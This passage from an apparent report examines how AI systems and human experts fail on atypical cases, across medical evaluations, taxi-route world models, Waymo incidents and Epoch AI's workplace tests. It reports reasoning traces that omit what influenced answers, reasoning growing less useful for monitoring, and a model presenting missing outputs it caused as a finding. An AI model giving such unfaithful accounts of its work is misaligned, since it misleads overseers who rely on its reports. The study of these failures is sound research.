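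Six models will answer five urgent-care cases with and without extended thinking. Medical students answered the same cases in the first half of 2026, and five experienced clinicians will also answer them. Examiners will grade the responses without knowing who or what wrote them. The models will then answer 100 more cases, graded only by AI judges, if the judges agree closely enough with the examiners on the first five. Agha and colleagues require agreement rather than correlation because a judge that gave every response one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the examiners. No model will judge answers from its own model family, since AI judges can favor them.

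The results are due in winter 2027. Agha and colleagues mention two earlier studies of this kind. One tested 21 models and found that they usually reached an accurate final diagnosis but were weaker at listing alternatives and handling uncertainty. The other graded models' reasoning on 1,453 cases and found that they often skipped critical steps.

The new study may be less informative about atypical cases. Seven cases were written for the first phase, but two were dropped because the clinicians on the panel could not all agree on the ideal answer. The remaining five are probably clearer than many real cases. The prompt also requires reasoning in all four domains, so a model may write about its uncertainty only because the prompt requires it.

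### Whether the trace explains the answer

Agha and colleagues say that they grade the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. A model could choose a diagnosis because it is common and then write a convincing argument from the patient's symptoms. The argument might get a high grade even though it played no part in the choice.

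Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by asking a question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used this method and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

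The test can show that a trace left out one influence, but the rest of the trace may still be accurate. A trace that mentions the hint may still omit other influences that nobody tested. A trace is more likely to affect the answer when the model can't solve the problem without writing down the steps, because the later steps then depend on the earlier ones.

Newer models can solve more problems without writing out intermediate steps. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning traces may therefore become less informative as models improve.

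This makes it harder to interpret Chen and colleagues' classification of diagnostic errors, which relied on what the models wrote. GPT-5 may have mentioned the decisive evidence without using it, or the reverse. The chess players' reports were also unreliable, since they said they were looking for alternatives but their eyes stayed on the familiar solution.

### Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge

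Brittleness does less harm if the solver can recognize when it needs help. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne et al., 2025) tested whether language models can do this, using a benchmark called MetaMedQA. Metacognition is awareness of one's own thinking, including what one does not know. Besides ordinary medical questions, the benchmark has questions whose correct answer is missing from the options and questions that can't be answered from the information given. The models also rated their confidence.

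Griot and colleagues found that models with expert-level exam scores often failed to recognize gaps in their knowledge and had difficulty adjusting their confidence and identifying unanswerable questions. This agrees with the overconfidence that Kim and colleagues measured by asking models the same questions repeatedly.

However, these failures may not have a single cause. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reused the benchmark's 1,373 questions to test two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5.5. It argues that a model may be good at one kind of self-assessment and bad at another. It distinguishes four kinds: using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones, noticing that the correct option is missing, noticing that a question has no known answer, and declining to answer.

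Suppose a model reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. But a hospital that has a doctor review only answers with confidence below 80% would miss every mistake. The hospital could fix this by raising the threshold to 93%, whereas no threshold would help if the model were equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

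The format may also affect the result, because models trained on exams may have learned to always pick an answer. Noticing missing information is different from noticing that a familiar cue is misleading, so a model could flag every unanswerable question and still be confidently wrong about the altered cases in MedEinst, which contain all the necessary information.

### A street map behind correct directions

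Researchers can also test whether a model has learned the structure of a subject or only how to produce answers that usually fit it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, without giving them a map. A model that had learned the streets from the directions would have a world model, an internal representation of how its subject works.

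Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from a model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. But legal next steps can be weak evidence that a model has learned the streets, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of the game Connect Four that has 1,000 rows. A player may drop a disk into any column that is not full, so a program that chose columns at random, without any record of the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

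They therefore introduced detours, which replaced some of a model's turns with other legal ones. The table shows the percentage of routes that stayed valid at different detour rates per turn. The last column shows the percentage of intersections that researchers could identify from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. It comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), a later study of the same kinds of model.

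| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% | Identifiable intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 99.6% |

The shortest-path model's training routes averaged about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1%, the chance of at least one detour on a route of that length is

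1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%.

About 31% of the routes failed, so the model apparently recovered from very few detours. A test without detours would have made it look as good as the model trained on random walks.

#### Missing maps and lost positions

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from having learned the street map. When they drew the map implied by its routes, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few random mistakes could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

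Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model did contain an accurate map. They read its internal activity with probes, simple programs that learn to extract a particular piece of information, and with related methods. A probe can recover information that a model never uses, so they also edited the activity. While the taxi was at one intersection, they made the model represent it as being at another, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model chose the turn that was right for the new location. Edits that used random intersections produced that turn in only 8%.

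The model made errors when it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger. It lost track mainly when the taxi had made many moves but was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the situations in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test used to draw the map. They were atypical for this model, even though the streets and rules had not changed.

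Some of these mistakes are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so a model that confuses two of them will often still choose a legal turn. It can then recover its position from its record of recent positions. A test of legal turns therefore misses many of the errors.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With frequent detours, the share of rides in which the model reached its destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The map was therefore usable, but correcting the position did not prevent every failure.

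The models trained on shortest paths, by contrast, seem to have missing knowledge. Researchers could identify few intersections from their activity, and a probe recovered only 23.5% of the streets in one model and 12.2% in the other, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk model. The random-walk model's failures are closer to blocked knowledge, except that interference blocks it rather than a familiar answer. Training on more varied routes could teach a model the streets, while a model that already has the map may need practice on long trips far from the destination.

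Driving routes suit this kind of research because researchers had a complete, correct map and knew exactly which intersections and streets to look for. Medicine has no equivalent list, so failing to find a concept inside a medical model may only mean that researchers looked for it in the wrong form.

### Partial rules in physics and arithmetic

A model can also predict accurately without having learned the law behind its predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three co-authors trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

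*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and *r* is the distance between them. The model's predictions did not follow this law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

An orbit is a regular curve, so a model can continue it from earlier positions without calculating any forces. Such a model will predict familiar orbits accurately, but that accuracy gives little reason to trust it on a question about forces. However, the evidence comes from the model's outputs after further training. Beckmann and colleagues' results make it harder to rule out that the model had learned something closer to Newton's law that the further training did not use.

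Arithmetic provides more direct evidence of partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how several language models solve short arithmetic problems. They found a small set of important neurons (individual units of the network), each of which responded to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range. Each neuron made some answers more likely, and their combined effect explained most of the models' accuracy. For 47 + 38, for instance, one rule might favor answers in the eighties and another might favor answers ending in 5, which together give 85 without either rule performing the addition.

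Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar split in how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, another case in which a model's explanation did not match the process researchers observed.

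Partial rules are not always shortcuts. For example, the last digits of two whole numbers always determine the last digit of their sum. A rule about approximate size is more likely to fail on numbers that were rare in training. Finding partial rules in a model does not by itself show that the model will fail, because brittleness depends on how well the rules cover unusual cases and whether they agree there.

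### How much of a model researchers can explain

This kind of analysis takes a lot of work, even for one type of problem in a small model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

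Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it uses monitors based on them in its products. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a tool could help show whether the decisive evidence in a medical case was represented in a model's internal activity but missing from what it wrote. The translation can also be wrong, so researchers would still need to change that activity and check whether the diagnosis changes.

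Some researchers are more optimistic about a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in even the largest models can now be understood, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of flaws in their design and in the tools used to study them. If this is right, researchers could look for partial rules in many subjects besides arithmetic, but they would still have to work out how thousands of understandable neurons combine on an untested case.

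## Failures recorded in real work

Laboratory studies can show why a solver fails on an atypical case, but not how often such cases arise, because the researchers choose how many to include. Records from hospitals, roads and offices can show how often they arise and what harm the failures cause. These records are harder to interpret, because real work seldom supplies a matching case without the misleading feature.

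### Heart attacks without chest pain

Chest pain is the usual sign of a heart attack, but some patients arrive with other symptoms, such as shortness of breath. *Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Mortality Among Patients With Myocardial Infarction Presenting Without Chest Pain* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) compared the two groups in a registry of 434,877 US patients with confirmed heart attacks.

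| | With chest pain | Without chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 67% | 33% |
| Average delay before reaching the hospital | 5.3 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Diagnosed with a confirmed heart attack at admission | 50.3% | 22.2% |
| Received treatment to reopen the blocked artery | 74.0% | 25.3% |
| Died in the hospital | 9.3% | 23.3% |

By these figures, the one-third of patients who had no chest pain accounted for about 55% of the deaths. Doctors' mistakes can explain only part of this. These patients took longer to get to the hospital, were on average seven years older, and more often had diabetes. After Canto and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, the odds of dying were 2.2 times as high without chest pain as with it, down from 3.0 times before adjustment. Some of the remaining gap may reflect more severe heart attacks rather than worse care.

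The registry also left out everyone whose heart attack went unrecognized. Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000) came closer to counting these patients in *Missed Diagnoses of Acute Cardiac Ischemia in the Emergency Department*. They studied 10,689 people who came to emergency departments with symptoms of possible heart trouble, and followed up those the doctors sent home. Of the 889 who had a heart attack, the doctors had mistakenly sent home 19, or 2.1%.

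Patients were more likely to be sent home by mistake when the usual signs were missing. Pope and colleagues studied patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, a related condition in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. The odds of being sent home were 2.7 times as high for those whose main complaint was shortness of breath, and 3.3 times as high for those whose electrocardiogram was normal or unclear.

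Emergency physicians learn in training that a heart attack can occur without chest pain, so missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation. But the study does not show that a lure kept them from using that knowledge. Experimenters make sure that a case contains the decisive evidence, whereas a real patient with a normal electrocardiogram may have none. Some of the 19 heart attacks may have been impossible to recognize with the information the doctors had.

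### Language models and patient records

In *Evaluation and Mitigation of the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Decision-Making*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested language models on hospital records from 2,400 patients. Each patient had one of four common abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. The models started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory results and scans, whereas an exam question would have given them all the facts at once.

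The models diagnosed the patients significantly less accurately than physicians did, and they did not follow diagnostic or treatment guidelines. Their answers also depended on the order of the information they received, a weakness that later appeared in tests with altered benchmark questions. The way of working was unfamiliar because the models had to decide what information to request. The diseases were common, so rare content cannot explain the failures.

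These were open-weight models from the Llama 2 generation, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the more recent emergency-room comparison, o1 did at least as well as two physicians on real patients. Hager and colleagues' patients also all had one of the four diseases, so the study could not test how a model handles someone whose illness merely resembles appendicitis. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recommend testing on representative consecutive patients, included as they arrive rather than selected by their final diagnosis.

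### Robotaxis in a power cut

Some of the best-documented failures of deployed AI involve driverless taxis. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights on major roads. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

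However, the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that a maneuver is safe. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. About 7 requests arrive each minute, so the staff can keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask every 20 minutes, 40 requests arrive each minute and the queue at first grows by 30 a minute. Once 200 cars are waiting, the next one waits 20 minutes for an answer.

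A test with one car at one dark signal would miss this failure, because the car would get its answer promptly. The number of dark signals across the city was what made the event atypical. Many successful crossings on ordinary days are also weak evidence about such an event, because failures with a shared cause are not independent.

Remote help may have failed in other ways. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

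Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that by January 2026, Waymo was updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. The update could help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or flood might overload the remote staff for a different reason.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

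In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month.

Waymo's average record was strong. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. The agency inferred from this mileage that other similar incidents had probably occurred.

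Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a letter in which the Austin school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Five of them happened after November 5, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about software updates. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

Cars in Austin kept passing stopped buses after the recall, according to Education Week (2026), and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry into a January 12 incident and the earlier ones in Austin. It had not determined the probable cause as of September 2026.

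NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped for a bus, or were stopping, and then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its arm. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so a simple failure to detect it does not explain why they drove on.

The recall report also mentions features that keep Waymo cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. If one of these features made the cars start moving, a rule that is useful elsewhere overrode the correct response, much as a familiar solution blocks a better one in the Einstellung effect. But the cars may instead have incorrectly identified when the stop had ended, and the published description doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

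The repeated repairs resemble what happened with the Go programs, which learned to resist one version of a trap and then lost to others. To confirm this, investigators would have to show that the later violations involved new variations on the original situation. If the update failed to correct the original fault, the violations would be evidence of a bad repair.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

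It is less clear what counts as an atypical case in office work than it was with the power cut and the school buses. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the same standard as its employees' work.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

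*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the October round. Yet GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index at the time and Fable 5.1 ranked below it, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). This mismatch was the reverse of the one in November, when models with similar index scores performed differently on the work.

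Both comparisons rest on few tasks. The October round had 11. Suppose that the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks is then

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points,

and the 95% margin is about 17 points either way. With that much variation, a 17-point gap would only just count as statistically significant. The gap still matters to Epoch, whose own tasks these are, but it is weaker evidence about which model would do better at another employer.

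#### Unusual cases or ordinary quality

Most of the reported failures were in the ordinary quality of the work. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. Models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In the November round, they reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. These tasks were routine for Epoch's staff, and the chart task had no misleading cue that would explain the clutter.

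One failure from October looks more like brittleness. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Missing answers often do mean that a model could not solve the problem, but here the low limit caused them. Giving GPT-6 Astra the same task with an adequate limit would show whether it can tell the two causes apart.

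Models also tended to rely on their first attempts, like the chess players who stopped looking after finding the smothered mate. But a first attempt can be poor even without a lure, for example because the model does not recognize good work. There was some evidence of this in the November round, where models preferred their own output to better human work.

Epoch's test shows that benchmark scores can overstate usefulness at work, but it does not divide the tasks into typical and atypical ones, so it cannot show that brittleness is the reason. Open-ended tasks could count as atypical for models, which train heavily on problems with answers that a program can check, and Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined tasks. But the term "atypical" explains nothing if it covers every task that a model does badly.

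The percentages measure how much of the grading standard the work met. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. A model that meets 65% of the requirements on each task has completed none of them to the required standard, so its score does not mean that it could take over 65% of the tasks, as it could if it had done that share perfectly.

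### Missing denominators and selective records

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail. For the 19 incidents in Austin, the opportunities are the stopped school buses that Waymo's cars had met. If the cars had met 500, they failed 3.8% of the time. If they had met 10,000, they failed 0.19% of the time. The 100 million miles can't replace this count, because most of them involved no school bus and most were in other cities.

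The 7,000 crossings during the power cut, by contrast, are a count of successes, so calculating a failure rate also requires the number of cars that got stuck. A single car could also cross many signals before it stalled, so the failure rate per signal would look low even if a large share of the fleet blocked traffic at some point.

The number of recorded failures also depends on how closely people look for them. Video cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations. A district without cameras might have had as many violations and reported none. After an incident becomes news, people may look for similar ones, and the count can rise even if the cars have not become worse.

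Accident files omit most errors for a related reason. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a 1947 study by Paul Fitts and a colleague of why military pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong controls. These mistakes were relatively common, but pilots often noticed them in time, and the rest usually led to an accident only when combined with another problem. An archive of crashes would therefore contain few of the mistakes, mostly those that coincided with other problems.

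Task selection can also make a system look worse than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. This makes sense for a test of what models still cannot do, but the average then leaves out work that Epoch has already partly automated.

### Hindsight

Anyone who investigates a failure knows how it ended. Woods and Cook describe two errors of judgment that result from this knowledge. One is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In a 1991 study, anesthesiologists read descriptions of identical care with either a bad or a neutral outcome. They consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral.

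Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began in the 1970s, participants estimated how likely several outcomes of an event had been. Those who had learned the actual outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it and warned them about the bias. People also misremember what they themselves knew beforehand.

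Reviewing only the failures makes the missed cue look obvious. Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department short of breath and 30 of them are having a heart attack. An investigator who reviews only the missed heart attacks will find shortness of breath in every file and may conclude the doctors ignored a clear warning. But the doctors saw the same symptom in 970 patients who were not having a heart attack. Whether they made a mistake depends on what else distinguished the 30, and the investigator cannot learn that from the missed cases alone.

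Woods and Cook recommend asking why an action made sense to the person at the time, given what they knew, what they noticed and the goals they were trying to balance. They call this local rationality. It allows for blocked knowledge because it includes limits on which knowledge a situation brings to mind. But investigators can rarely confirm that knowledge was blocked, because after the accident the person also knows the answer.

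Hindsight also affects how people judge AI developers. After the San Francisco power cut, it seems obvious that thousands of dark signals would overwhelm the remote staff. Waymo had foreseen the dark signals but evidently not how many requests the staff would receive at once. Judging the company fairly would require knowing which other emergencies it had considered beforehand and how likely each had seemed.

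A developer who has kept the old version of the software can rerun it on a recorded situation, with and without a suspected cue. A person retested this way would remember the accident, which could affect the result, but software restored to its old version is unaffected by it. For the school buses, engineers could replay a violation in a simulator with the priority-vehicle feature turned off. If the car then remained stopped, the feature was probably responsible. If the simulation reproduces the original failure, this test would be close to the chess experiment with the moved bishop.

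### What the records can settle

Consistent with the experiments, doctors in the heart-attack studies who had a good overall record made more mistakes when the usual signs were absent. They were treating ordinary patients in a field they were trained in, so the mistakes cannot be attributed to an artificial puzzle. Atypical cases can also be common, since one in three of the registry's heart-attack patients had no chest pain.

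They are much weaker evidence about causes. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) question how far biases found in college students doing artificial tasks can explain a disaster, particularly if the researchers have not studied the disaster in detail. This objection applies less to the experiments with chess masters and heart specialists, which tested people in their own fields. Even so, a mechanism found in an experiment may have played little part in a particular accident, where fatigue, a confusing display or conflicting goals could have mattered more.

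Woods and Cook say researchers are often good at predicting what kind of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how often. The experiments can suggest that a doctor who misses a heart attack will tend to choose a more familiar explanation for the symptoms, but they cannot predict how many heart attacks a hospital will miss next year. Hospitals have to measure that themselves by following up the patients they send home, as Pope and colleagues did.

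The present records also cannot show whether AI systems are more brittle than people doing the same job. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries does not measure how its cars behave around school buses, and the 19 incidents do not show that its cars do worse than human drivers, who also pass stopped buses illegally. A district could compare the two directly by using bus cameras to count every vehicle that met a stopped bus, as well as those that passed it, and calculating the same failure rate for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets.

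## Designing an evaluation that reveals brittleness

To compare the same case with and without its misleading feature, an evaluator usually has to write both versions. The evaluator names a simplification the model may rely on, writes cases that expose it, has experts check the cases, tests people on them, runs the model several times on each one, scores the answers, and reports the scores by type of case. Feltovich and colleagues laid some of the groundwork in 1991 when they proposed guidelines for testing medical students.

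### From testing students to testing models

The guidelines recommend aiming questions at known misconceptions. Many students, for example, believe that resistance in the vessels is the only thing that opposes blood flow. Beta blockers raise that resistance, yet doctors prescribe them to lower blood pressure, so students with this belief will struggle to explain how the drugs work. An evaluator testing a model can instead target a suspected shortcut, such as always choosing the most common disease for a symptom, and write cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

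Questions should also require students to combine ideas they learned separately. In one example, the student reads about four patients with different heart problems and has to find the principle that connects them. The answer is the law of Laplace, which relates the tension in the wall of a hollow organ to its size and pressure. Students probably learned it in a lesson about the lungs. A model may have read texts that already connect the law to heart problems, and the evaluator usually can't check. The evaluator can instead ask about each idea alone, then pose a problem that needs both.

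Another guideline is to ask for causal explanation. For example, two patients with heart failure have the same blood pressure, pulse and cardiac output. One has an old condition that drugs had controlled but that has now returned, while the other has developed heart failure for the first time during treatment for high blood pressure. The student must explain how each patient reached this state and predict what will happen next. For models, the predictions are better evidence than the explanations, because a written explanation may leave out what produced the answer. The evaluator can change one cause in the case and see whether the prediction changes with it.

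Feltovich and colleagues also want long cases, since short questions leave out the complexity that makes understanding fail. But length alone can lower a model's score, as happened when researchers put the car-wash question inside long prompts, so each long case needs a short version with the same decisive facts.

Finally, they recommend several overlapping tests of the same material, because any single test shows only part of a student's understanding. For example, a student might be asked to diagnose a patient, choose a treatment and predict the course of the disease. The same method works for models and takes little effort. A model that diagnoses a blood clot in the lung but then recommends an asthma inhaler has failed to use its own diagnosis.

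Some of the advice does not apply to models. The questions were meant to correct misconceptions as well as reveal them, but answering a test does not change a model's parameters. If developers later train the model on the questions, its score on them is no longer good evidence. Models may also lack the students' misconceptions and have others that no teacher would expect, such as a dependence on sentence patterns.

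### Finding cases worth testing

Good cases take experts a long time to write, so evaluators have to choose their topics carefully. Feltovich and colleagues began by interviewing teachers, students and practicing doctors about concepts that were both important and hard to learn. They then surveyed teachers at medical schools across the United States and Canada. Teachers may not know why a concept is hard, and may underestimate the difficulty of other concepts, so the researchers followed the survey with laboratory studies of students.

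The same caution applies to experts who suggest atypical cases for a model. They know their field's traps, but the chess experiments showed that experts can be bad at predicting who will fall for one. Records of past failures are a useful supplement because they contain real cases, but they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

Evaluators can also have a program generate many cases and keep the ones that make the model fail. Researchers used this method to find the ring strategy that defeated superhuman Go programs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A domain expert should therefore check whether each case could plausibly occur.

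Selecting cases by failure also distorts the score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing any case on each attempt, and an evaluator tries 1,000 cases and keeps the 200 it fails. If the model answers those 200 again, it will fail only about 40. A second model of equal ability would also fail about 40, but it would look five times better if the evaluator compared those 40 failures with the first model's original 200. Both models need a fresh run, preferably on cases chosen without using either model's results.

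### Writing each case in three versions

To distinguish knowledge a model lacks from knowledge a lure keeps it from using, an evaluator can write each item in three versions: a typical case, an atypical case with the lure, and the same atypical case without it. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the model treats all breathlessness in people with asthma as asthma. In each version, the model has to say which diagnosis the doctor should consider first.

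| Version | Medical history | Other details | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Asthma | Breathless and wheezing after a night in a house with cats | Asthma attack |
| Atypical, with lure | Asthma | Breathless after a 12-hour flight, clear lungs, one swollen calf | Blood clot in the lung |
| Atypical, without lure | Nearsightedness | Breathless after a 12-hour flight, clear lungs, one swollen calf | Blood clot in the lung |

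The typical case shows whether the model can use the familiar cue correctly. It also catches a model that answers "blood clot" to everything. The version without the lure shows whether the model can find the right diagnosis from the remaining evidence.

This version replaces asthma with an irrelevant condition instead of deleting it, so the length and structure stay the same. The replacement has to be neutral. A previous clot, for example, would point to the right answer, and the model might solve the case without considering the flight or the swollen calf. The decisive evidence must also be strong enough to justify the answer in both versions, because a history of asthma makes asthma a more likely diagnosis.

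Asking directly whether a long flight and a swollen calf suggest a clot is a simpler but weaker check, because agreeing with a stated connection is easier than making it. A model that passes the direct question and fails the case may be unable to apply the fact even without a lure. If so, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the lure stopped the model from applying a fact it could otherwise use.

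Comparing a set of tricky questions with a set of ordinary ones is weaker still. Kim and colleagues found that models did much worse on mARC-QA than on 254 ordinary questions about clinical knowledge. The two sets have different content, so part of the drop may come from greater difficulty unrelated to the lures.

### Checking the cases and testing people

Experts should answer the cases before they see the answer key, since a wrong answer is easier to accept when it comes with an explanation. However, a good lure may fool the experts too, so keeping only the cases on which they agree may discard the most effective lures. One solution is for experts to solve the version without the lure first, then see the lure and discuss whether it should change the answer.

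Faulty test cases matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the versions with a lure have a wrong answer key. A model that solves 150 cases without the lure will then be marked wrong on about seven or eight of them with the lure, even if the lure has no effect on it. Those errors are a small share of the total if the model fails 60 of the versions with a lure, but if it fails only ten, they may account for most of its apparent brittleness.

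Other experts, who had no part in writing or checking the cases, should then take the test. Each person should see only one version of an item, because they would remember it when answering another. For example, 30 doctors could be split into three groups of ten to answer 60 items, each with three versions. Each group would see 20 items in each version, with the versions rotated between groups so that each version of every item gets answers from ten doctors. At three minutes per case, the test would take each doctor three hours.

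Doctors' scores on the same cases help to interpret the model's. If a lure lowers the doctors' accuracy by 30 percentage points and the model's by 25, the model is no more brittle than the doctors on these cases. But the comparison can be unfair if too many cases contain lures, because doctors will start to look for them, while a model that answers each case in a new conversation can't detect the pattern. Adding typical cases to the doctors' test makes the lures less predictable.

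### Running the model and scoring the answers

A single answer to each version can't show that a lure kept the model from using its knowledge, because an inconsistent model will fail some cases it has just solved even if the lure has no effect.

The evaluator can instead run each version 15 times and use Kim and colleagues' limits for reliably right (at least 11 correct answers) and reliably wrong (at most 4). They chose these limits because the 90% confidence interval for the model's true success rate then lies entirely above or below one half. The evaluator could count a case as blocked only if the model is reliably right without the lure and reliably wrong with it.

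This rule removes most of the false alarms. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a case whether or not the lure is present. With one run per version, it would solve the case without the lure and fail it with the lure 25% of the time. With 15 runs, the chance of at least 11 correct answers is 5.9%, and so is the chance of at most 4. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

0.059 × 0.059 ≈ 0.35%.

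The drawback is a third category of cases, those on which the model is inconsistent. The evaluator should report how many there are instead of forcing them into one of the other two categories.

#### A worked example

Suppose now that an evaluator has 200 items and that the model is consistent on all of them, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Solved with the lure | Failed with the lure | Total |
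|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without the lure | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Failed without the lure | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

The model solves 75% of the atypical cases without the lure and 47.5% with it. Of the 150 cases it can solve, the lure makes it fail 60, so the blocked share is 60/150 = 40%. The standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 150) = 0.04,

which gives a 95% interval of about 32–48%.

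The 45 cases that the model fails both ways reflect missing knowledge, assuming the cases are sound. They make up 43% of its 105 failures, and the other 60 (57%) reflect blocked knowledge. Giving the model more medical information might help with the 45, but making it compare its first diagnosis with the alternatives may be more useful for the 60.

The model solves five cases only when the lure is present, compared with 60 that it solves only when the lure is absent. If the lures had no effect, these numbers should be roughly equal, so the difference is strong evidence of an effect. The five cases are worth examining more closely because the supposed lure may have contained a useful hint.

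The evaluator should also record which wrong answer the model gave. If most of the 60 failures were "asthma", the lure probably led to that answer. If the model gave many unrelated diagnoses, the added detail may have disrupted its output in some other way. The trap rate in MedEinst counts only the familiar wrong answer, so it would miss these other failures.

#### Comparing two models

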